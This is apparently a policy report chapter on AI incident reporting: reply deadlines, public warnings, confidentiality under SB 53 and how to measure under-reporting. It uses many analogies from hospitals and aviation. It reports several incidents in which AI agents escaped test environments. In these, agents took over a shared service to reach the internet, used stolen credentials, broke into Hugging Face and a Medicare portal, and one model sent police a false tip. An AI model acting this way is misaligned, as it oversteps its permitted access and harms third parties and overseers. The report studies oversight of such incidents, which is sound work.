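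Changing the assumption would probably make little difference. If Hugging Face had found the server address only on the day it went public, a call would still have reached OpenAI three days before the alert. If it had found no address at all, the outcome would have depended on the log search at hour 3. OpenAI's agents had been posting stolen Hugging Face credentials on their message board since 10 July, so a careful search would have had a good chance of finding them.

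The contact point would need a prepared set of questions as well as a telephone. The two companies were in touch on 17 July but did not compare evidence. Both also dealt with law enforcement, according to Hugging Face and KQED, but the companies made the match themselves. A duty officer should therefore ask every developer specific questions, such as whether any of its agents had reached the internet without permission that month.

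False alarms would take some staff time, but not much. If the contact point sent 30 warnings a month to each of eight developers and each search took three hours, the total would be 720 hours a month, or about half of one employee's time at each company.

A warning to Hugging Face in May could have been more useful than one in July. On 13 and 26 May, OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the later attack. But if OpenAI had traced the activity and warned Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have searched for other exposed tokens and cancelled them. On 10 July the agents found 14 more exposed tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, and the break-in began the next day.

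## Sending the lessons back to reporters, operators and the public

Once an emergency is over, the receiving body still needs to answer the person who reported it, share the lesson with organisations that run similar systems, and possibly warn the public about something they still use. The table shows all three messages for the invented home-care agency whose scheduling agent cancelled nurses' visits.

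| Message | Who gets it | Example | Who it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | The manager and the patient's daughter | "An update caused the fault. The supplier has repaired it." | The supplier, whom the manager already knows |
| Lesson | Other agencies and makers of scheduling software | "Test your agent with two patients at one address." | Nobody |
| Warning | Patients of every agency that uses the app | "If your nurse does not come, phone this number." | The app and its version |

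### Answering the person who reported

Hospital staff often give lack of feedback as a reason for not reporting incidents. In 2006 Evans and colleagues published a survey of 186 doctors and 587 nurses in six South Australian hospitals. Both groups named lack of feedback more often than any other obstacle, with 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses citing it. Garbutt and colleagues surveyed about 1,100 American doctors in 2008 on what would make them more willing to report errors. Of these, 85% wanted evidence that reports led to improvements, and 88% wanted confidentiality.

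People who say they don't report incidents because "nobody ever replies" may have other reasons that are harder to admit, such as fear or laziness. Most of the British patients who reported side effects without expecting a reply said they would do it again. But a patient may report only once in a lifetime. Engineers who test AI agents are more like nurses, who see incidents every month and learn whether reporting is worth the trouble.

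European law sets deadlines that an AI office could copy. Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, an authority normally has seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to tell the person who made it what it has done or plans to do. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send monthly updates to employees who report through their internal channels, but it does not require the state to answer people who report to its portal.

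Replying takes little time. An office that received 10,000 reports a year and spent five minutes answering each would need about 830 hours, or half of one employee's working year. The reply can be a refusal, as long as it gives a reason. The air traffic controllers who wanted to move the helicopter route near Reagan airport recalled getting no explanation, so they had no reasoning to challenge. Replies to confidential reporters should go to a private address, because a letter sent to their workplace could expose them to their employer.

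### Lessons for people who run similar systems

NASA has published a bulletin called CALLBACK every month since 1979. Each issue covers one theme, such as misheard clearances, with anonymous extracts from pilots' reports. Anyone can read it and search the database of reports behind it. NASA warns users that it has not verified the reports and that they are not a representative sample. Even so, a pilot who has just misread a chart can find out in minutes whether others have reported the same mistake.

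Nobody has to read CALLBACK or act on it, but the Federal Aviation Administration can issue a binding airworthiness directive if a hazard is serious and the remedy is known. A directive describes the unsafe condition, lists the affected aircraft, and sets out what owners must do and by when. The day after a panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the agency grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until their operators had inspected them.

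An AI regulator could use bulletins for hazards that take many forms, such as agents that get around restrictions to finish a task, and directives for hazards that companies can check for. After the July breach, the regulator might have directed every developer running hacking tests to confirm, before the next run, that its agents could not reach the internet through a shared service. SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services the power to issue such an order.

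Existing rules do more to collect lessons than to share them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, points out that the EU does not require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. It recommends that regulators ensure that developers share these lessons and check that companies carry out their planned fixes. In October, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents in which an AI agent breaks through its operator's controls. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the guidance sets up channels for sharing information about such incidents and near misses with the agencies. It also asks developers to write after-action reports, which could supply material for a bulletin if someone were assigned to edit one.

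### Naming the product

A public warning is much more useful if it names the product. The EU's Safety Gate does this for dangerous goods other than food and medicines. When a national authority finds, say, a toy with a battery that a child can swallow, it sends an alert to the other countries, and the European Commission publishes the brand, a photograph, the risk and the measures taken. Authorities sent 4,137 alerts in 2024, the most since the system began.

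In the United States, section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act slows the public naming of companies. The Consumer Product Safety Commission must normally give a manufacturer at least 15 days to comment before publishing information that would identify it, and must take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate and fair. If the Commission decides to publish over the manufacturer's objection, it must give another five days' notice, and the manufacturer can go to court. Stricter rules cover the reports that companies file about their own products. The Commission can move faster if public safety requires it, as it did with Peloton's treadmill. Congress also exempted SaferProducts.gov from section 6(b).

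The law protects companies from false accusations, which the Ergobaby case shows are a real danger, but it can also leave customers with a warning they can't use. In May 2018 the Commission warned parents about inclined baby sleepers but named no brand. In April 2019 the magazine Consumer Reports linked one model, Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play, to at least 32 deaths, using data that the Commission had mistakenly sent it unredacted. Four days later, Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million of the sleepers.

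Doctors had a similar problem with medical devices. From the late 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some manufacturers report known problems in summaries that did not appear in its public database. Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that the public database held 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000. A surgeon who checked the public database would have concluded that staplers rarely failed. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released 5.7 million reports. It now makes summary reports of malfunctions public.

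### How few people act

Even a named warning reaches only some of the people at risk. In 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that consumers returned, repaired or otherwise dealt with only about 6% of the recalled products they owned. When companies could contact buyers directly, the figure was about half. Car recalls do better, partly because manufacturers can find owners through registration records. The US Government Accountability Office put their average completion rate at about 65% between 2000 and 2008. Some consumers who didn't respond to a recall had thrown the product away years earlier, so these figures somewhat overstate consumers' carelessness.

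Even among consumers who had seen a recall notice, about a third kept using the product, according to a European Commission survey. EU rules that took effect in December 2024 therefore require companies to contact every affected customer they can identify. The rules also ban reassuring language from recall notices, including the words "voluntary" and "precautionary" and the statement that nobody has reported an accident.

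AI companies have contact details for most paying customers, and they can repair a model that runs on their own servers without asking customers to do anything. Neither advantage helps the patient whose nurse did not come, because the patient has no account with the developer and may not know that an AI agent plans the visits. A warning to that patient has to go through the home-care agency, so a regulator should require deployers to pass warnings on and confirm that they have done so.

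### What a warning should contain

In 1990, Mileti and Sorensen reviewed decades of research on disaster warnings and found that people respond better when a warning identifies its sender and the hazard, where and when it will strike, and what to do. People also tend to check a warning with friends or other sources before acting, so conflicting official messages can delay their response by hours. The equivalent warning for an AI incident would explain what happened, who is exposed, what they should do now, and what nobody knows yet.

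Officials sometimes hold back a warning because they fear that false alarms will teach people to ignore the next one. The evidence for this is mixed. Dow and Cutter studied residents of the Carolinas who faced two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. The first largely spared many of them, but this false alarm had little effect on whether they left for the second. For tornadoes, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that expected deaths were 12–29% higher in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

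Repetition seems to be a bigger problem for people who get warnings all day. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied computer reminders to American doctors and found that acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. An engineer reading security alerts is in a similar position. A regulator should therefore send a warning only to organisations that use the affected system, and combine minor matters into a monthly bulletin.

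Officials also worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly. Vague wording such as "there is some uncertainty" reduced it more. The home-care agency would do better to write "between 10 and 40 patients" than "a number of patients". In experiments in Denmark and the United States, Petersen and colleagues (2021) found that openness about a Covid vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing to take the vaccine.

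### Rewriting a notice from OpenAI

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, at 2.42 am Canberra time, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

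The email described a "security vulnerability". Its published passages say that a model "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions" and list the files the model read. They are fairly precise about the technical facts, but they read like an ordinary tip about a bug, and Services Australia handled it as one. Staff spent the next few days checking whether the vulnerability was real. Here is a version that a duty officer could act on, with invented details in the last two rows:

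| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Subject | An OpenAI agent broke into your Medicare statistics server on 19 June |
| What happened | The agent entered through the public reporting page without a password. It read program files and settings, took some non-public data, and created a test file. You did nothing to invite this. |
| Who is exposed | We have found no sign that it read patients' records, personal information or passwords. Anyone else who finds the same flaw could use it until you close it. |
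| What to do now | Restrict the reporting page today. Keep the server's logs from June onwards. Phone our duty officer, who has the agent's records, on this number at any hour. |
| What we don't know | Whether anyone else has used the flaw, and whether our agents entered other Australian systems. We will write again by 5 p.m. tomorrow, even if we have nothing new. |

OpenAI should also have phoned the agency or Australia's 24-hour cyber security hotline, and it could have sent a shorter notice on 12 August. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company later admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. In its public apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI promises to work with the country on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. By then the company had linked its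 models' activity to three other Australian bodies, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

Anthropic had a delay too. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, as Hoefer recounts. Anthropic found the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay was in detection, and a template for notices can't make detection faster.

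### Secrecy under the AI laws

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and the legislature a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. Californians get this summary instead of the reports filed under SB 53, which they cannot obtain through the state's public records law. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The news site CalMatters notes that the summary will not tell the public which models were involved. An earlier draft of the bill, described in an analysis for the California State Assembly, would have required the attorney general to publish a summary of all incident and whistleblower reports.

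New York's first anonymised account is due in 2028. The EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and does not require them to publish reports of serious incidents.

There are good reasons to withhold some of this. A report may describe a flaw that others can still exploit, or a training method that competitors would like to copy. It may also show what engineers knew and when, which, as Hoefer observes, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Companies that expect their reports to be made public will have lawyers write them.

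The first reason to publish is that people cannot protect themselves from a product they cannot identify. Outsiders also need evidence to check what companies and officials tell them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement, and that the science of losing control of AI is too young for auditors simply to verify companies' claims. The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, which Marta Ziosi co-wrote, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy, but a summary that nobody can check would be weak evidence.

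In CircleID, Gabriel Accascina proposes a compromise of "reports confidential, lessons public". Any exception would have to be narrow, documented, reviewable and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out risks, but it could not be the only judge of what was safe to publish. Aviation supports the idea, since NASA has published extracts from pilots' reports for decades while the number of reports kept growing.

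The rule would have worked well for the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service on 5 July. Within days, a regulator that knew of it could have published a two-sentence notice saying that agents in a test environment had taken over a shared service and used it to reach the internet, and advising readers to check whether their own agents could do the same. The notice would not have needed to name the company. It might have prompted Anthropic to search its own records about two weeks earlier than it did.

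A general lesson is not always enough. One about agents and government websites would not have told Services Australia's staff which server to inspect. Victims need the full facts about what happened to them, regardless of what the public is told. People still using a dangerous product need to know its name, as parents did in 2018 when they had only the general lesson about inclined sleepers.

A lesson can also be wrong. A regulator that based a bulletin on Anthropic's first explanation of its break-ins, which the company later withdrew, would have told other developers to check their network connections but not their models' behaviour. Those developers could not have discovered the mistake from the bulletin. Regulators should therefore state how firmly the evidence supports each lesson, and let independent researchers read the underlying reports under a duty of confidentiality.

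With these additions, the rule is a sound default. Reports stay confidential, the lessons are made public, victims get the full facts, and warnings include names whenever people need them to protect themselves. California's yearly summary falls well short of this. A line saying that developers reported three incidents, one involving internal use, would satisfy the statute but teach other developers nothing. The law's reporting section also does not provide for bulletins between summaries. If only one or two companies report in a year, removing their names will not hide their identities, so the office may be tempted to remove useful details as well.

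### Dealing with journalists before the facts are settled

Journalists may learn of an incident before the regulator does. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. OpenAI confirmed its agents' activity on the German wiki a day after Reuters reported it, and promised a disclosure framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). A press officer who gets a journalist's call about an incident should pass it straight to the staff who take reports, because it may be the first report of the incident.

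People who communicate risks can be tempted to reassure the public. During Britain's epidemic of mad cow disease, ministers said for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister offered his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to humans, and people felt betrayed. A public inquiry concluded in 2000 that officials had not lied, because they believed the risk was remote, but that the campaign of reassurance had been a mistake.

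The US National Transportation Safety Board has a better approach. At the scene of a crash, it gives regular briefings on confirmed facts and declines to discuss the cause. An AI regulator can do the same with a short statement prepared in advance. The statement should cover what the regulator has confirmed, what it is still checking, what people should do in the meantime and when the next update will come. Officials should give that update on time even if they have learned nothing new, because journalists will otherwise quote whoever is willing to talk.

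Naming the developer needs more care than describing the event. Hugging Face got this right on 16 July, when it published what the intruders had done and said it did not know whose model they had used. If the evidence is circumstantial, a regulator can often confirm receiving a report without revealing its contents, as the European Commission did over the wiki.

Companies and governments also worry about who will speak first. Information Age reports that the Australian documents show government staff wondering whether OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. The two sides can agree on when to make an announcement, but people at risk should not have to wait for it. If a journalist has the story before engineers have closed the flaw, the regulator can explain the danger and ask the journalist to withhold technical details that would help an attacker, but it should not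 ask for the whole story to be held. When the regulator gets something wrong, it should publish a dated correction alongside the original statement.

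## Measuring whether a reporting system improves safety

A regulator can reply to everyone who files a report and publish every lesson without knowing whether the reporting system has made anyone safer. The number of reports doesn't show this either, because a rise may mean that more has gone wrong or that people have become more willing to report. Suppose AI agents cause 1,000 incidents in one year and companies report 10% of them. The next year the agents cause 500 incidents and companies report 30%. Reports rise from 100 to 150 even though incidents halved.

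A low count can also mean that incidents are going unreported. American nursing homes must report residents' serious falls to the federal government, which publishes each home's rate so that families can compare homes. In *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) used hospital bills to identify 42,236 falls that had put a resident in hospital with a major injury. The homes had not reported 18,369 of them. Homes with the lowest published fall rates had failed to report almost two-thirds of their falls, compared with about one-third at homes with the highest rates. This is partly because unreported falls lower the published rate, which is why families can't trust a low one. One New York home with the top overall rating had reported 3 of its 13 falls.

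### How much goes unreported

To measure under-reporting, researchers need another way of finding the same events. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review by Hazell and Shakir, covers 37 studies from 12 countries. In each, researchers searched intensively for side effects and checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. General practitioners seemed to report serious reactions more often than reactions overall, with medians of 80% and 95% unreported. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was still 95%.

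Such a figure is too uncertain to correct the official count reliably. If 94% of reactions go unreported, the real number is about 17 times the number of reports. But the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, which would mean multiplying by about 6 to 50. A newer review by García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, looks at why professionals fail to report and does not update the 94%.

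There is a newer estimate for hospitals. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. Doctors reviewed the records that showed signs of trouble and found 302 cases of harm. The inspector general then asked the hospitals which of these their staff had reported internally. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* repeated the study ten years later, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the detailed figures.

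| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients left hospital in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Cases of harm that hospitals answered about | 293 | 266 |
| Systems counted | Incident reporting only | Incident reporting and other surveillance |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Not captured | 253 (86%) | 49%, with another 16% unclear |
| Investigated | 28 of the 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |
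| Led to changes | 5 | 11 |

Hospitals caught most of the 94 cases by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. The earlier study did not count cases caught in these ways, so the rise from 14% to 35% does not show that nurses and doctors became more willing to report.

The 2012 study is more useful on why staff don't report. Hospital managers thought staff had not recognised 62% of the cases as reportable. Staff had reported every patient fall, but only 1 of 17 catheter problems and 2 of the 18 cases that ended in death or permanent disability. None of the 34 hospitals whose managers gave interviews kept a list of events that staff had to report, so HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies write one. An AI developer's engineers could also dismiss an agent's odd behaviour as normal.

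A legal duty did not ensure that hospitals reported harm either. Of the 94 cases in the later study, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 to the authorities. The hospitals reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

Reporting can be much more complete when an event is hard to miss and embarrasses nobody. Wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft often leave a dent or a dead bird, and Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of them are reported to the US authorities.

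All these figures are calculated as if the researchers' own search were complete, which it rarely is. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared British hospital records with reports to the Yellow Card scheme for 20 types of drug reaction. Some types had no Yellow Card reports, but others had up to 30% more reports than hospital records, so the hospital records must have missed some cases too.

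### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

Researchers can use the overlap between two incomplete lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose developers report 60 break-ins by their agents and victims report 50, with 15 on both lists. Developers reported 15 of the victims' 50, or 30%. If developers also reported 30% of all break-ins, their 60 reports are 30% of the total, which must be 200:

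60 × 50 ÷ 15 = 200

Together the lists contain 95 different break-ins (60 + 50 − 15), so about 105 of the estimated 200 are on neither. The estimate is rough because only 15 break-ins are on both lists. A standard 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 130 to 260.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a break-in's chance of being on the other. It also assumes that analysts can tell when two reports describe the same event. The table shows what happens if those assumptions fail and the true total is still 200.

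| What goes wrong | Developers' list | Victims' list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 50 | 15 | 200 |
| Victims copy some reports from the developers' list | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Analysts fail to match five pairs of reports | 60 | 50 | 10 | 300 |
| Developers and victims notice different kinds of break-in | 60 | 50 | 5 | 600 |

Copying adds to the overlap, which makes the total look smaller than it is. In the second row, the victims learned of many break-ins only from the developers. The developers therefore seem to have reported 60% of what the victims found, which makes it look as though they know about most break-ins.

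The public AI incident databases all rely heavily on news stories, so an incident that makes the news may appear in several of them, and one that doesn't will probably appear in none. Comparing them using capture-recapture would mostly estimate the number of newsworthy incidents. The method also can't count events that neither source can detect, such as hidden bias in a hiring program.

A random audit of developers' logs would be a better second list, because the auditor would see a random sample of incidents. The auditor could then check how many of those incidents developers had reported, as the inspector general did with hospital records. If the auditor found 20 reportable incidents and developers had reported three of them, the reporting rate would be about 15%. With so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%, but even at 38% the regulator would be missing most incidents.

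### Whether hospital reporting reduces harm

Finding more incidents improves safety only if someone acts to prevent future ones. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies published since 1999. Eight compared reporting with other ways of finding errors, such as reading medical records, and gave no firm evidence that reporting works better. In an Australian intensive care unit, reporting found more preventable incidents than a record review, at lower cost, after senior doctors had encouraged staff to report. Elsewhere, record reviews found many cases that nobody had reported.

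The other 35 studies looked at what changed because of reports. Several hospitals changed their procedures, and some recorded fewer errors afterwards. At one hospital, medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year after a second person began checking each prescription before it went out. A cancer department in Chicago reported fewer treatments of the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body after it introduced checklists and pauses before radiotherapy.

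Stavropoulou and colleagues call such corrections "single-loop learning", because the organisation fixes an error without questioning its goals or habits. They found some evidence of this, but little evidence that patients' outcomes improved or that managers addressed deeper causes. Many of the studies described projects in a single department, and some did not measure safety after the change. At Johns Hopkins Hospital, staff won awards for reporting hazards, and 25 of the 29 resulting improvements had lasted. But the hospital had introduced other safety projects at the same time, so the researchers could not tell which project had affected its safety culture.

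Some of the positive results are also measured using data from the reporting system being evaluated. A secure psychiatric hospital in Wales used its reports to find when violence was most common, then changed staffing and added therapy groups. Reported incidents fell over the next two years. Violence probably did decrease, since an assault on a nurse is hard to ignore, but the fall could also have occurred because staff grew tired of filling in forms and reported fewer incidents.

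Macrae (2015) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that health care copied the wrong part of aviation's approach to safety. Airlines had spent decades learning to investigate accidents before they set up reporting systems, and they use a report as a reason to start an inquiry. Hospitals built the databases without the investigators needed to follow up reports. In Macrae's words, "we collect too much and do too little". Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in England's national system, and each new report of an ordinary fall added little to what was already known. Macrae sees repeated reports of the same kind of event as a sign of good reporting but poor learning.

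The inspector general's figures on investigations fit this criticism, and later work suggests the problem has lasted. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, a 2025 study, cites earlier research in which only 3% of processed reports came with written advice on preventing a repeat. However, the evidence for more investigation is also thin. Macrae advised the parliamentary inquiry that led to England's health care investigator, but the investigator's effect on patients' safety is still unclear.

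A more direct test is to measure harm without using reports. The inspector general read patients' records and found that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* puts the figure for October 2018 at 25%, so there was no large improvement. All 189 hospitals in the 2012 study had reporting systems. This does not prove that the systems failed, because harm might have risen without them.

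### Whether reporting made flying safe

Supporters of AI incident reporting often point to aviation, which has become much safer. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Confidential reporting grew over the same period, but so did several other things that prevent crashes.

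| Possible cause | When US airlines adopted it | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Jet engines | Late 1950s and 1960s | Fewer crashes after engine failures, starting before 1976 |
| Ground-proximity warnings | Mid-1970s | Fewer crashes into hills, mainly among aircraft with the equipment |
| Advanced simulators and teamwork training | 1980s | Fewer crew errors at each airline after it retrained its pilots |
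| Collision-avoidance equipment | By the end of 1993 | Fewer mid-air collisions, with no similar fall in other accidents |
| NASA's confidential reporting system | From 1976 | Larger falls in hazards that pilots reported and somebody fixed |

Accident rates were already falling steeply before NASA opened its reporting system in April 1976, so the system can't explain the early progress. Its effect on later accidents is hard to isolate because the crash that led to it, TWA Flight 514, also led the Federal Aviation Administration to require ground-proximity warnings on large airliners. A simple comparison of accidents before and after 1976 would count lives saved by the warnings as lives saved by reporting.

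But these causes can overlap. John Lauber, a psychologist who co-wrote NASA's first report on its reporting system, also helped develop the training that teaches crews to question a captain's mistake. If pilots' reports improved that training, some of its benefit came from reporting.

Fatal accidents are now too rare for researchers to separate the causes by comparing airlines that joined reporting programmes at different times. Suppose an airline makes a million flights a year and averages one fatal accident per five million flights. It would expect two fatal accidents in a decade, or one if a reporting programme halved the risk, and nobody could tell that difference from luck.

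Researchers could count near misses instead, since they are far more common. Stavropoulou and colleagues cite estimates of up to 300 near misses for each event that causes harm. Counting them works only if near misses and accidents have the same causes, which *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a 2025 paper on improving hospital reporting, describes as a premise of incident reporting. The counts should also come from radar or flight recorders rather than pilots' reports, because a new reporting programme will lead pilots to report more near misses.

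American Airlines may offer a natural experiment. Its reporting programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 over a dispute about discipline, while its engines and simulators stayed much the same. If flight recorders showed that unstable landings then became more common on routes where pilots had been reporting problems, that would be good evidence that reporting improves safety. The dispute may have affected pilots in other ways, so researchers would need a similar airline for comparison.

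Another approach would be to follow a random sample of reports, count how many led to a change, and check whether the hazards addressed then became less common than similar hazards that nobody had acted on. Reports can prevent accidents only if they lead to changes, as the warnings before the Reagan airport collision showed.

Reporting probably helped make flying safer, because airlines can act on a misleading chart or a confusing radio call only if somebody tells them about it. But the accident record does not show how much reporting contributed, and it gives no reason to expect an AI reporting system to cut accidents on its own.

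### Indicators for an AI regulator

An AI regulator can't wait decades for an accident record to build up, but it can track whether reports arrive early, come from the companies responsible and lead to lasting repairs.

| Indicator | Good sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents the regulator first hears about from outsiders | Falls | Outsiders may have given up reporting |
| Time from the event to its discovery, and from discovery to the report | Falls | Incidents that nobody has discovered are missing |
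| Time from the report to the repair | Falls | A quick repair may not work |
| Repeat incidents with the same cause | Fall | Staff may code the same fault under different names |
| Share of reports answered with a decision and a reason | Rises | Automatic replies may count as answers |
| Share of outsiders' confirmed incidents that the developer also reported | Rises | One may have copied the other |

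The regulator should read reporting and closure times together with the number of reports and the kinds of changes made. In 2023, 16 hospitals and clinics in South Africa's Western Cape took a median of less than 24 hours to report their most severe incidents and four days to close them, according to *Implementation of the patient safety incident guideline in district health services*. But the improvements mostly concerned how staff behaved. A hospital can tell nurses to be more careful within four days, whereas it may need months to replace a confusing pump. The number of reports also ranged from none at one facility to 148 at another.

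Average time to discovery tends to look too short at first, because the incidents that take longest to find enter the figures last. An average for Anthropic's break-ins calculated in July 2026 would have been too low, because the company did not find the January break-in until August. The regulator should therefore revise each year's figure as older incidents are discovered.

Companies will also try to improve any number that affects their reputation. Nursing homes had a reason to hide falls because the government published their fall rates. If a regulator ranked AI developers by the share of incidents that outsiders reported first, a developer might report every trivial event to improve its percentage. Random audits would help because a developer can't choose which logs the auditor reads.

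### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the public will not know how many reports developers filed in its first year, if any, until California publishes its first summary of incidents in 2027. Disclosures by companies, victims and journalists give a rough idea of some indicators.

Of five disclosures in 2026 about AI agents breaking into or taking over other people's systems, only Anthropic's came first from the developer. A victim, outside researchers or journalists disclosed the other four, which involved Hugging Face, the German wiki, Meta and Google. That is a poor result, but the five cases are not a random sample, since any that a company successfully hid can't be on the list. The regulator may also have heard about some of the five privately before the public did.

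Companies were often slow to discover incidents. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack a week after it ended, but Anthropic took about three months to find its April break-in and about seven to find its January one. After its agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and at least another 29 to email the agency responsible for the portal.

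Repair times need to be checked against repeat incidents. After the takeover of its internal service, OpenAI resumed its tests within two days, but the agents were back on the internet the next day. A regulator that measured only the time to repair would have judged the response a success.

No public figures show how many reporters the Office of Emergency Services has answered. The public also can't compare the office's files with other sources, such as the 80 or more losses of control that the attorney general says OpenAI admitted. If the office had no reports of these, that would show that many incidents go unreported to it, but it would not prove that OpenAI broke the law.

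Because SB 53's reporting threshold is so high, the rate of compliance would be a poor measure of whether the law improves safety. Mission Local writes that the law did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German wiki cases, or the Hugging Face breach. Developers could have filed every report the law required in 2026 without telling the state about any of these incidents.

The office could answer some of these questions in the state's first summary without naming a company, since most of the indicators are totals or averages. It could publish the number of reports from developers and from the public, how long each group typically took to report, how many reports described a fault the office had seen before, and how many people received an answer. If developers filed no reports, the office should state that in the summary, along with whether anyone checked their logs.
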